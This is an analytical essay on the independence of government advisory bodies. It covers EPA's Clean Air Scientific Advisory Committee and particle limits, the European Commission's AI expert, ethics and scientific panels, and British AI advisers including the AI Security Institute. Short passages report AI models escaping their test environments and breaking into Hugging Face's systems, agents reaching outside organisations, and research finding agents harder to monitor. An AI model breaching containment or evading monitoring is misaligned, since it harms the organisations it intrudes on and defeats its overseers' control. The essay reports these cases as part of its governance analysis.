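In a later case about ozone, the D.C. Circuit (2013) allowed EPA to set a limit of 0.075 parts per million, although the committee had unanimously recommended one between 0.060 and 0.070. The judges noted that the committee had not made clear whether its range reflected a scientific finding that higher levels cause harm or a judgment about how much protection the public should have. EPA needs scientific grounds to reject a finding, but its administrator may weigh an uncertain risk differently from the committee and say why. EPA's duty to explain is strongest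 when advisers separate their scientific findings from their policy recommendations.

### Grants as a conflict of interest

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He exempted state, local and tribal governments. Pruitt said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years.

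The argument for the rule has some merit. Agency money can also influence advisers, because a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to contradict the officials who award it. Members may also have to judge a pollution limit partly on research that the agency funded, perhaps including their own. If the FDA screens its advisers for payments from drug companies, it seems inconsistent for EPA to ignore its own payments to advisers.

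Critics replied that a grant pays for research, not for an opinion, and that EPA awards grants by competition, with outside scientists judging the proposals. Ethics rules already required members to stand aside when the committee discussed their own work. The rule on grants was also one-sided, because employees of companies that EPA regulates and officials of state agencies that received EPA money could still serve. Since EPA is a major funder of research on air pollution and health, the rule excluded many of the people who knew most about the subject.

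In the 2006 dispute, the committee openly opposed the administrator even though its members could hold agency grants, so the grants evidently did not tie them to the political leadership. But the committee and the career staff largely agreed, so the case cannot show whether grants make advisers reluctant to criticise the staff. That is the more plausible worry, because career staff outlast political appointees. Disclosing every grant and having members stand aside from judging studies they worked on would address that concern without excluding the field's specialists. The same rule could cover studies that a member's company had paid for.

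Three federal courts ruled against EPA in 2020 over its ban on grant recipients serving as advisers. A trial judge in New York found in February that the agency had given no adequate reason for changing its long-standing practice. In March, an appeals court in Boston revived another challenge that a lower court had dismissed. In April, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the ban was arbitrary because EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that ordinary ethics rules were enough. None of these judges decided whether grants bias advisers, so a better-justified ban might survive.

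EPA dropped the ban after it had been in force for more than two years. While the ban applied, the administrator chose the members of the air committee, which gave its advice on fine particles in December 2019. The court victories against the ban did not reopen that advice.

GAO, Congress's auditor, found other problems in July 2019. When EPA appointed 20 members to the air committee and the Science Advisory Board in fiscal year 2018, it skipped a step in its own procedure, and the files did not contain the staff's reasons for proposing candidates. About 23% of the financial disclosure forms GAO checked lacked an ethics official's dated signature. Without the missing paperwork, outsiders can't tell whether the administrator passed over people his staff recommended, though the gaps don't prove that politics decided the appointments.

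### The panel that met without its sponsor

The committee's seven members cannot cover toxicology, epidemiology, atmospheric chemistry and medicine in any depth, so for decades EPA added a panel of specialists for each pollutant to work alongside them. The law that protects the committee does not mention these panels. In October 2018, during a review of the particle limits, EPA disbanded the particle panel, which had about 20 members.

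The remaining committee's chair was Louis Anthony Cox, a consultant whom Pruitt had appointed. In April 2019 he wrote to the administrator, Andrew Wheeler, that the committee lacked the expertise to judge the standards, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026). The network is a group of former EPA staff critical of the current administration, but the first Trump administration had chosen the members of the committee that sent the letter. EPA appointed a pool of consultants to answer the committee's questions and did not bring back the panel.

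The former panel members then reconvened on their own on 10 and 11 October 2019. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting, and the members reported directly to EPA, advising an annual limit between 8 and 10 micrograms. The Union's *Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group* presents this episode as the model for a similar body that the Union now supports.

The panel had several advantages over a typical outside critic. EPA had chosen its members for their expertise, they had already begun the review, and they finished 14 months before the agency decided, early enough for their advice to enter the record. But working outside the agency weakened their position. EPA must answer significant public comments, but its special duty to explain why it departs from advice applies only to the official committee's advice. Sponsorship by an advocacy group also gave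 opponents an easy reason to discount the panel's findings, though the members donated their time. The panel's advice did not change EPA's decision.

### From 12 micrograms to 9

In December 2020 Wheeler kept the annual limit at 12. The official committee had not reached consensus. Some members thought the evidence linking particles to deaths and serious illness was still too uncertain to justify a change. Others stressed newer studies that found harm in places with averages below 12.

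Wheeler compared the limit of 12 with the average of the pollution levels in the main American studies based on air monitors. That average was 13.5, so the limit looked protective. His successor, Michael Regan, started from the lowest average in any key American study, which was 9.3, and set the limit just below it, at 9. The choice of method explains much of the difference between the two limits. Averaging gives weight to studies of dirtier places, which provide little evidence about whether cleaner air is safe. Starting from the lowest figure relies heavily on one study, at concentrations where the effect is smaller and other causes of illness are harder to rule out. The law requires a margin of safety, which favours Regan's method but does not determine a specific number.

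The advice had also changed after Regan dismissed the committee in 2021 and appointed a new one, with a new particle panel. The new committee unanimously concluded that the limit of 12 was too high. Most members recommended 8 to 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. The panel that had met on its own in 2019 had recommended the same range as the majority, but the two recommendations were not fully independent, because Lianne Sheppard, the new committee's chair, had belonged to that panel.

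Two members of the old committee also sat on the new one. One of them had supported keeping the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre but changed his position after reading the newer studies. The studies therefore explain at least one changed vote, which is some evidence against the view that each administration got the advice it had appointed people to give. The other five seats had new members, so for those votes the effect of the studies cannot be separated from the effect of the appointments.

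Regan's rule took effect in 2024, and industry groups and a coalition of states challenged it. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld it in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges accepted Regan's explanation for changing course, which relied on new studies, the committee's unanimous advice and a reassessment of the older evidence.

### Dismissing everyone

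Regan's dismissal of the whole air committee was an "unusual step", according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. EPA's *Administrator Wheeler Reappoints Members to Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2020) shows that Cox and James Boylan, a Georgia air official, had started second three-year terms in October 2020. Six months later both were off the committee. The Clean Air Act sets out who must be on the committee but does not require an administrator to have a reason for removing a member.

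Michigan Public (2025) reported that members of both EPA committees learned by email on 28 January 2025 that the agency was resetting the membership. Donald Trump's second term had begun only days earlier, and his EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, had not yet arrived. Some of the members had held their seats for only four months.

| | 2021, under Biden | 2025, under Trump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who lost their seats | Everyone on both committees | Everyone on both committees |
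| Reason EPA gave | The previous administration had scrapped specialist panels and skipped normal appointment procedures | The previous administration had politicised the committees |
| Time until a new air committee | 11 weeks | Just over 13 months |
| Dismissed air committee members who returned | 2 of 7 | None |
| Academic researchers on the new air committee | Most members | None |

EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the members of the new air committee, which Cox chairs again. Two members work for companies, one for the steelmaker Nucor and the other for Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black. Zeldin had 64 nominees to choose from, according to *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers* (Reilly, 2025). Many of those he passed over were academics, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and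 Guillén, 2026).

The legal requirement for a physician on the committee does not guarantee expertise in air pollution. According to Joselow (2026), lung doctors, heart doctors and others who had studied air pollution held the physician's seat for 50 years. Zeldin gave it to Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist and political commentator. His appointment meets the wording of the law because an ophthalmologist is a physician.

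Two other members work for state environmental agencies, in Texas and Indiana. Both states are asking the Supreme Court to overturn the 2024 limit, and the Texas agency is a party to the case, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. These members are more closely connected to a dispute than most of the drug panel members whose industry ties researchers have studied. Such connections don't necessarily determine how a member votes. Boylan worked for Georgia's air agency when he joined the unanimous advice to lower the limit, and Georgia later sued to overturn the new limit.

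The National Association of Scholars, a group with ties to Cox and to another new member, the statistician Stanley Young, expects the new appointees to improve EPA policy. Its *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* describes the dismissals of 2021 as having "little precedent and dubious legality". The 2019 letter also counts in Cox's favor, because it contained a warning that his sponsor can hardly have wanted. He and his colleagues may yet surprise both supporters and critics, but they have no protection when they give such warnings, because an administrator can replace them at any time.

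Zeldin had to appoint members because the law requires the committee to exist. No law requires EPA to keep its Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee. Its members' terms ended in February 2026, and EPA had not replaced them by that September, when former members wrote to Zeldin in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children’s Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). Former air advisers formed an independent group in July. Like the 2019 panel, it can publish advice but cannot require EPA to explain why it disagrees.

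### What the courts could protect

The courts protected the limit better than the committee. In November 2025, while the air committee had no members, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 rule, but the judges refused. A ruling for EPA would have removed the limit without the agency having to propose a replacement, invite public comment or explain why it had departed from the committee's unanimous advice. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes the request as part of a wider pattern of asking courts to cancel rules the administration no longer wants to defend. In July a court in California ordered EPA to identify the areas that breach the limit by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

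The 9-microgram limit therefore stayed in place after the advisers who recommended it had gone. A published recommendation remains on the record, and a later administrator who wants to depart from the resulting rule has to give reasons. This is a considerable advantage over the unsigned doubts of Japan's reactor advisers.

But the ruling also gave the current administration a quicker way to loosen the limit. To uphold the 2024 rule, the judges had to decide that EPA may revise a limit between its five-year reviews without first re-examining all the science. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) observed that this affects what the agency can do now. Zeldin could propose a looser limit in the same way and ask his own committee for advice. If its members agreed with him, he would have little trouble meeting the duty to explain. He would still have to answer the studies that Regan relied on, which no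 administrator can dismiss, but he could cite his advisers' support in court, as Regan did.

Both parties have now replaced the whole committee, which could weaken its influence with judges. *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a commentary on Mondaq, argues that agreeing with the committee has been "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a limit to survive in court. The ozone case shows that this goes too far, but judges have clearly given the committee's views great weight. They had good reason to while members served out their terms under administrators of either party, because a committee that the agency had not picked for a particular decision could embarrass it, as happened in 2006. Once each new administration appoints its own committee, agreement between the committee and the agency is weaker evidence that a limit is sound. Judges may then stop giving the committee's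 advice much weight, even when its members disagree with the administration.

The two dismissals differed. Regan filled the seats within weeks, kept two of his predecessor's appointees and restored the specialist panel, while Zeldin's agency left the committee empty for more than a year. Regan could also argue that he was correcting appointments made under a rule that courts had found unlawful. But he could have restored the panel and filled seats as terms expired, though he would have had to wait for advice he trusted. Dismissing everyone made it easier for the next administration to do the same and describe it as a reset.

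## The European Commission's AI expert group, ethics group and scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, both promotes AI and enforces the main European law on its risks, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency has no duty to promote the industries it regulates. Since 2018 the Commission has taken advice on AI from a temporary expert group with many industry members, a standing ethics group, and a scientific panel that can formally alert the regulator to a dangerous model.

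### Promoter and regulator in one organisation

In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make Europe a leader in AI. The plan included up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training the largest models. At a Dublin summit in November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven, costing about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that leaders there discussed AI's dangers as well as its benefits. The Commission also has an Apply AI Strategy to promote the technology's use. The EESC, an EU body that represents employers, unions and other groups, supports the strategy, and its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) describes the aim as moving AI "from research and hype to real use".

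The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The same office invites European AI companies to present their products to a network of centres that help businesses adopt new technology, according to the European Commission. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe.

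The Commission doesn't regard these jobs as conflicting. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, argued in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that there would be "no adoption without trust in the technology". If so, safety rules help the industry grow. But a sponsor that values rules for the trust they create may be content with advisers who reassure people without preventing much harm.

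### The red lines of 2019

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, trade associations, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked them for ethics guidelines and then for policy recommendations. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018 and collected comments. In April 2019 it delivered the final guidelines, which were voluntary for companies.

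Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented European universities in the group. He and a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando drafted its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe*, these included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Ala-Pietilä asked whether the group could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" as well, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead.

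In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, before the guidelines were final, Metzinger (2019) listed red lines among the things they should contain and reported that none was non-negotiable any more. Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* and held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl largely responsible for the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, declined to comment. The group also removed a section on long-term risks. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on some of the lost text, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

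All of these accounts come from people who wanted stricter guidelines. They blame industry members and the chairman, and there is no evidence that a Commission official asked for the deletions. The Commission had chosen the members, so it didn't need to ask. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, it also refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

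The group's defenders can cite Metzinger, who called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Some critics also thought it better to stay in the group and argue. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that took money from technology companies, had a seat in the group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said the organisation had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, but was not "an anti-tech lobby".

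Voluntary guidelines cannot ban anything, so a list of prohibitions may have belonged in the expert group's policy recommendations. Those recommendations, published in June 2019, two months after the guidelines, included a proposed ban on AI systems that score people on a mass scale.

### What came back in the AI Act

The Commission didn't take up the recommendation at once. Its February 2020 White Paper on AI policy disappointed many members of the group. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. In the German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, they asked whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf.

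The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with a short list of banned practices. Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in 2024 with a longer list, and the bans took effect in February 2025, nearly six years after the guidelines. Metzinger's three examples had different fates:

| Proposed red line | Guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring of citizens by the state | A "critical concern" | Banned where it leads to unjustified treatment, for companies as well as governments |
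| Lethal autonomous weapons | A "critical concern" | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| AI that people can no longer understand or control | No red line, and no section on long-term risks | No ban, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks |

The advice that industry members had softened partly returned, most clearly on scoring, but it's much harder to show that the expert group brought it back. Civil society organisations and members of the European Parliament campaigned for bans between 2019 and 2024, and China's social credit system had made state scoring notorious. The group's June recommendation probably helped, because the Commission could cite a body that included industry. But a ban on scoring citizens also affected European companies very little. The red line on uncontrollable AI, which might have restricted the technology the Commission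 was promoting, came back only as a duty to manage risk.

Metzinger called the process *ethics washing*, the use of ethics work to delay or avoid binding rules. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that corporations cultivated ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. That motive is plausible for some members but hard to test. If he was predicting that debate would replace law, he was wrong, because the EU passed a binding law. The evidence on delay is mixed. In July 2019 von der Leyen promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office, so the guidelines had evidently not deterred the Commission from legislating. She then produced the White Paper instead, and the proposal came more than a year later. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, Metzinger called the European approach exactly right in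 principle and described trustworthy AI as a possible selling point against American and Chinese technology.

The group's record on the four tests is weak. It gave some adverse advice in its recommendation on scoring, but its members had negotiated away the rest. Its final texts were public, but outsiders learned about the deletions only because members talked. Its effect on the Act is uncertain. The Commission let the group's mandate end in 2020, which made dismissing it unnecessary.

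### The ethics group and the statement of November 2026

When the Commission appointed the expert group, it already had an ethics committee, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which dates from 1997 and has no seats for industry. That committee's March 2018 statement on AI set out principles that became the "cornerstone" of the later guidelines, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A sponsor with several committees can choose which one gets the decisive question, and here the Commission took principles from a group without industry seats and had a larger group with many industry members turn them into guidance.

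*Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), amended in 2024, sets the ethics group's rules. The group has up to 15 unpaid members. After an open call, a committee of three assesses the candidates, a commissioner proposes names and the Commission President appoints them for up to three years at a time. The members elect their own chair. The Commission must publish each opinion promptly, and members who vote against it or abstain may attach their reasons under their own names. A similar rule in the expert group would have let Metzinger publish his red lines alongside the guidelines.

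The ethics group's power to choose its own subjects has shrunk to what is, in practice, a right to suggest them. An earlier mandate let it advise "on its own initiative" and did not mention consent, according to CORDIS's *European Group on Ethics has mandate renewed*. Of five opinions it worked on during its 2001 to 2004 mandate, it chose the subjects of two, genetic testing at work and electronic implants in the human body. The Commission's President requested the other three, according to *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, on the website of a former member, Rafael Capurro. Under the European Commission's 2016 mandate, the group needed the Commission's agreement to work on its own initiative. Since 2021 the responsible department has also had to agree to the whole work programme. The department may rarely refuse, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because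 the group's discussions are confidential.

On 16 November 2026, the ethics group and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a small body of senior scientists that also advises the Commission, published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice", recommended against compromising existing legislation, and asked the EU to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures". They thought lower-risk uses of AI could advance faster, but that highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones needed stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. The Commission's news page called a joint statement from the two groups unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human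 agency* (2026).

When the two groups asked the EU not to compromise its laws, it had already postponed part of the AI Act. Under the Act as adopted, most duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, would have started in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The duty on some organisations to assess how their high-risk systems affect fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The groups' abstract doesn't mention the postponement, and the phrase "external pressures" plays down the Commission's role in proposing it.

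There are reasonable arguments for the delay. Companies cannot easily comply before regulators have written the technical standards, and the postponed duties still exist. The delay also left the rules for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. Whether the Commission has undermined the law depends mainly on whether the new dates hold. An adviser who feared a second postponement would have reason to object now.

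The two groups disagreed more directly with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. On 9 October she had said that existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The groups' position is partly compatible with hers, because they too rely on enforcing the AI Act, but they also want regulation to change as the technology does.

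The statement was mildly critical and was made public immediately. The Commission does not appear to have published a formal response by early December 2026, and the ethics group's mandate does not require one. It is too early to know whether the statement changed anything or what consequences the members will face. The two groups also called for greater "technological sovereignty", which the Commission wanted to hear because it is one of the justifications for the gigafactories.

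### The scientific panel and the qualified alert

The AI Act requires the Commission to have a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country may have more than three. The members nominated their chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, but the Commission appoints the chair.

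*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish declarations of interest, which the Commission had refused to disclose for the expert group. The ban applies only during their term, so former employees of AI companies can serve, such as Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. That seems sensible, since few outsiders know how companies test their models. No comparable rule limits members' financial dependence on the Commission, although it funds a great deal of European AI research.

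The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. It works as follows:

1. Any members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. The Act presumes the latter if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
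2. If the panel needs documents from a developer, its rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. The office has two weeks to decide and must explain a refusal.
3. A simple majority of all members, 31 of 60, must approve the alert.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with its reasons and the relevant facts.
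5. The office has two weeks to process it. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks then start only when the alert is complete.
6. The office either takes measures, after informing a board of representatives from the member states, or closes the alert. Measures can include demanding documents, evaluating the model or requesting changes.

This lets the panel act on its own initiative, which the ethics group can no longer do. The AI Office has two weeks to act on a warning from the panel. The American reactor advisers were guaranteed a public report in 1957, but the Atomic Energy Commission had no fixed deadline for acting on their general warnings.

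The alert procedure has several weaknesses. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents that the AI Office obtains. Even if all three vote for an alert, it needs another 28 votes from members who have not seen that evidence. The Commission's side appoints the rapporteurs, and the regulation leaves unclear whether an alert that members start themselves would have a rapporteur who could request documents. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they start on their own.

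The office must give the panel reasons when it refuses to obtain documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closes an alert. The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". It isn't clear whether an alert counts as an opinion, and the Commission could read the exception broadly if it regards European AI as strategic. Members who disclose confidential information risk dismissal, so no member could safely do what Thomas Murray did in 1956, when he read the reactor committee's conclusions to Congress.

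### No alert after the summer's incidents

The panel was only weeks old when, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also reached outside organisations that summer. The Commission held a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, the day Virkkunen declared the rules adequate. The UN's scientific panel had published an assessment of the Hugging Face breach more than two weeks earlier.

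By 5 December 2026 the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. The publication rules mean one could exist unannounced, but the panel has been working less formally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed since. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal cases could open as early as December.

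This is a sign of influence, but the panel has not yet had to resist anyone. An alert matters most when the regulator has missed a danger or would prefer to ignore it, and here the AI Office was already investigating. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so a case against either does little harm to the Commission's plans for European AI and may even help them. The Commission's two roles would conflict much more if the panel found a similar danger in a model trained by a European company at one of the gigafactories.

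Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it does not, the office may be unable to act on an alert from the panel about such a model, however good the evidence. Martino Lena points out that even where the Act applies, companies largely decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose those choices. The panel can therefore ask for a company's test results without learning which tests the company decided not to run.

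### How much control the Commission kept

| Lever | Expert group, 2018–2020 | Ethics group | Scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | Commission's choice | Commission decision | Required by the AI Act |
| Members | Commission chose them, many from industry | President appoints after an open call | Commission appoints after an open call; current ties to AI providers restricted |
| Question | Commission set the tasks | Own subjects only with the department's agreement | Members can start alerts at any time |
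| Staff and data | Commission secretariat | Commission secretariat | Secretariat from the AI Office and the Commission's research centre; office controls access to company documents |
| Publication | Final texts | Prompt, with named dissents | Opinions, with exceptions; unclear for alerts |
| Response | No duty | No duty | Two-week limit, but no duty to explain closing an alert |
| Removal | Mandate ended | Department can stop inviting members who no longer contribute effectively | Dismissal for breaking rules on independence or confidentiality |

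The Commission has given up more control with each successive AI body. It cannot abolish the scientific panel or stop it from discussing a subject, and it can dismiss members only on limited grounds, whereas an American EPA administrator can dismiss advisers without any. It has kept more control over the panel's evidence and what the public learns. The ethics group has better rules than the panel on publishing dissent, but its advice has no legal consequences.

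In 2018 companies sat in the same group as their critics and could bargain over its text. The Commission now hears from companies in separate bodies, including a forum of European AI developers, investors and industrial firms that it announced in *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. Companies can no longer edit the scientists' advice, but the scientists cannot see how the Commission weighs that advice against what companies tell it.

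The panel members' terms end in mid-2028. The Commission will then decide which of them to reappoint, and it doesn't have to give reasons for leaving someone out.

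## National AI advisers in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia each had a committee of outside AI experts and let it end. Each then funded an institute where government employees test AI models. Britain's institute has been running since 2023 and has a record to judge, while Australia's is much newer.

### Britain's AI Council, 2019 to 2023

Two cabinet ministers confirmed the appointments of the AI Council's 19 members, who included executives from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), BT and Mastercard, as well as academics and former officials. The government's web page *AI Council* describes it as an independent, non-statutory committee whose job was to "support the growth of AI in the UK" and promote its use. One of its three main tasks was "tackling negative perceptions" of AI so that businesses and the public would trust it more. Only the description of the data-sharing task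 mentioned safety or ethics.

The Council therefore shared its sponsor's mandate to promote AI. Members could still recommend rules as a way of building trust, but a member who publicly urged the government to slow down would have been working against part of the Council's official purpose.

In June 2023 former prime minister Tony Blair and former opposition leader William Hague published a report urging the government to dissolve the Council. They complained that the government's advisory channels had missed both the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) and its use in large language models until ChatGPT made headlines. Carter's *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council* reports that they wanted "meaningful input from leading global tech companies" instead. The complaint was serious, but a DeepMind executive already sat on the Council, so it is not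 obvious that replacing it with input from tech companies would solve the problem.

The Council met for the last time on 21 June. The government said members' terms of up to three years were ending, and it had already promised in March to review the Council's role. It said a "wider group of experts" would advise on AI and other subjects, alongside a new £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. It also invited former members to advise as individuals. Individual advisers may be just as frank, but they do not publish joint reports and cannot resign as a group.

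The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had set up in 2018, also lost its board of outside experts that September, when the members' terms ran out and the government did not replace them. Ministers had once planned to give the Centre a basis in law but never did. In 2024 the government renamed the remaining staff the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Centre had more results to show for its independence than the Council did. In 2020 it recommended that public bodies be required to disclose how they use algorithms in significant decisions about people, and the government later introduced a standard for publishing such information.

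### The AI Security Institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the government was "determined to seize" the opportunities of AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Deciding "what counts as bias and discrimination" was not central to the institute's work, and the department said it dealt with those subjects elsewhere.

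The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute's job is to gather evidence on AI's risks and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its staff test the most capable models, often before companies release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

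In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the department that housed the institute. His government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the civil service, according to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The business department took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

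The AI Security Institute is only partly separate from the officials who court AI companies. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office is supposed to promote growth through AI. Narayan, formerly the minister for AI opportunities, now works for both the prime minister's office and the business department. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When Leung gave up those roles, Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An adviser with both jobs can take a warning straight to the prime minister, but may also have to weigh it against projects she helped to start.

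The institute has no law of its own. The media once reported plans for a bill to make it an arm's-length body, which would have put some distance between it and ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The government's institute outlived its department in 2026 because ministers chose to keep it, and they could reverse that decision.

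Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were already worried in 2024 by reports that it could not get some developers' models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

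So the institute depends on AI companies and, indirectly, on the American government, as well as on its own sponsor. If it published a damaging assessment of a model, the developer could refuse to send the next one, a risk that committees without access to unreleased models don't face. There is no sign that its staff have softened a finding for this reason, though an outsider would struggle to tell if they had.

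The institute publishes selected results and withholds details that are sensitive for commercial or security reasons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of work, was the first public analysis of the trends its testers had observed.

In December 2026 the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reported the unwelcome finding that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected. The paper also mentioned an incident during the institute's own testing. The institute had recently moved to the Cabinet Office, which was trying to spread AI through the civil service, so the publication is good evidence that ministers have not silenced it.

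The finding is weaker evidence that the institute can resist government pressure. It concerns the models that companies build, most of them American, and a government can cite it as proof that its institute is world-class. It also did not advise the government against any of its own plans. Advising the civil service not to use a system that ministers had already announced would be a much harder test of the institute's independence.

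The US government's AI testing office has stopped publishing its research, which shows how quickly an in-house office can stop informing the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that about a week before the change, OpenAI had called for the office to be strengthened, so at least one of the companies the office tested saw some use in it.

### What MPs could find out

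Parliament can question the institute, but not easily. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The government was breaking up the institute's department that summer, which may explain the delay. Even in a meeting, MPs cannot count on hearing the staff's own opinion when it differs from the minister's, because under long-standing government rules civil servants who give evidence to parliamentary committees speak on behalf of their ministers.

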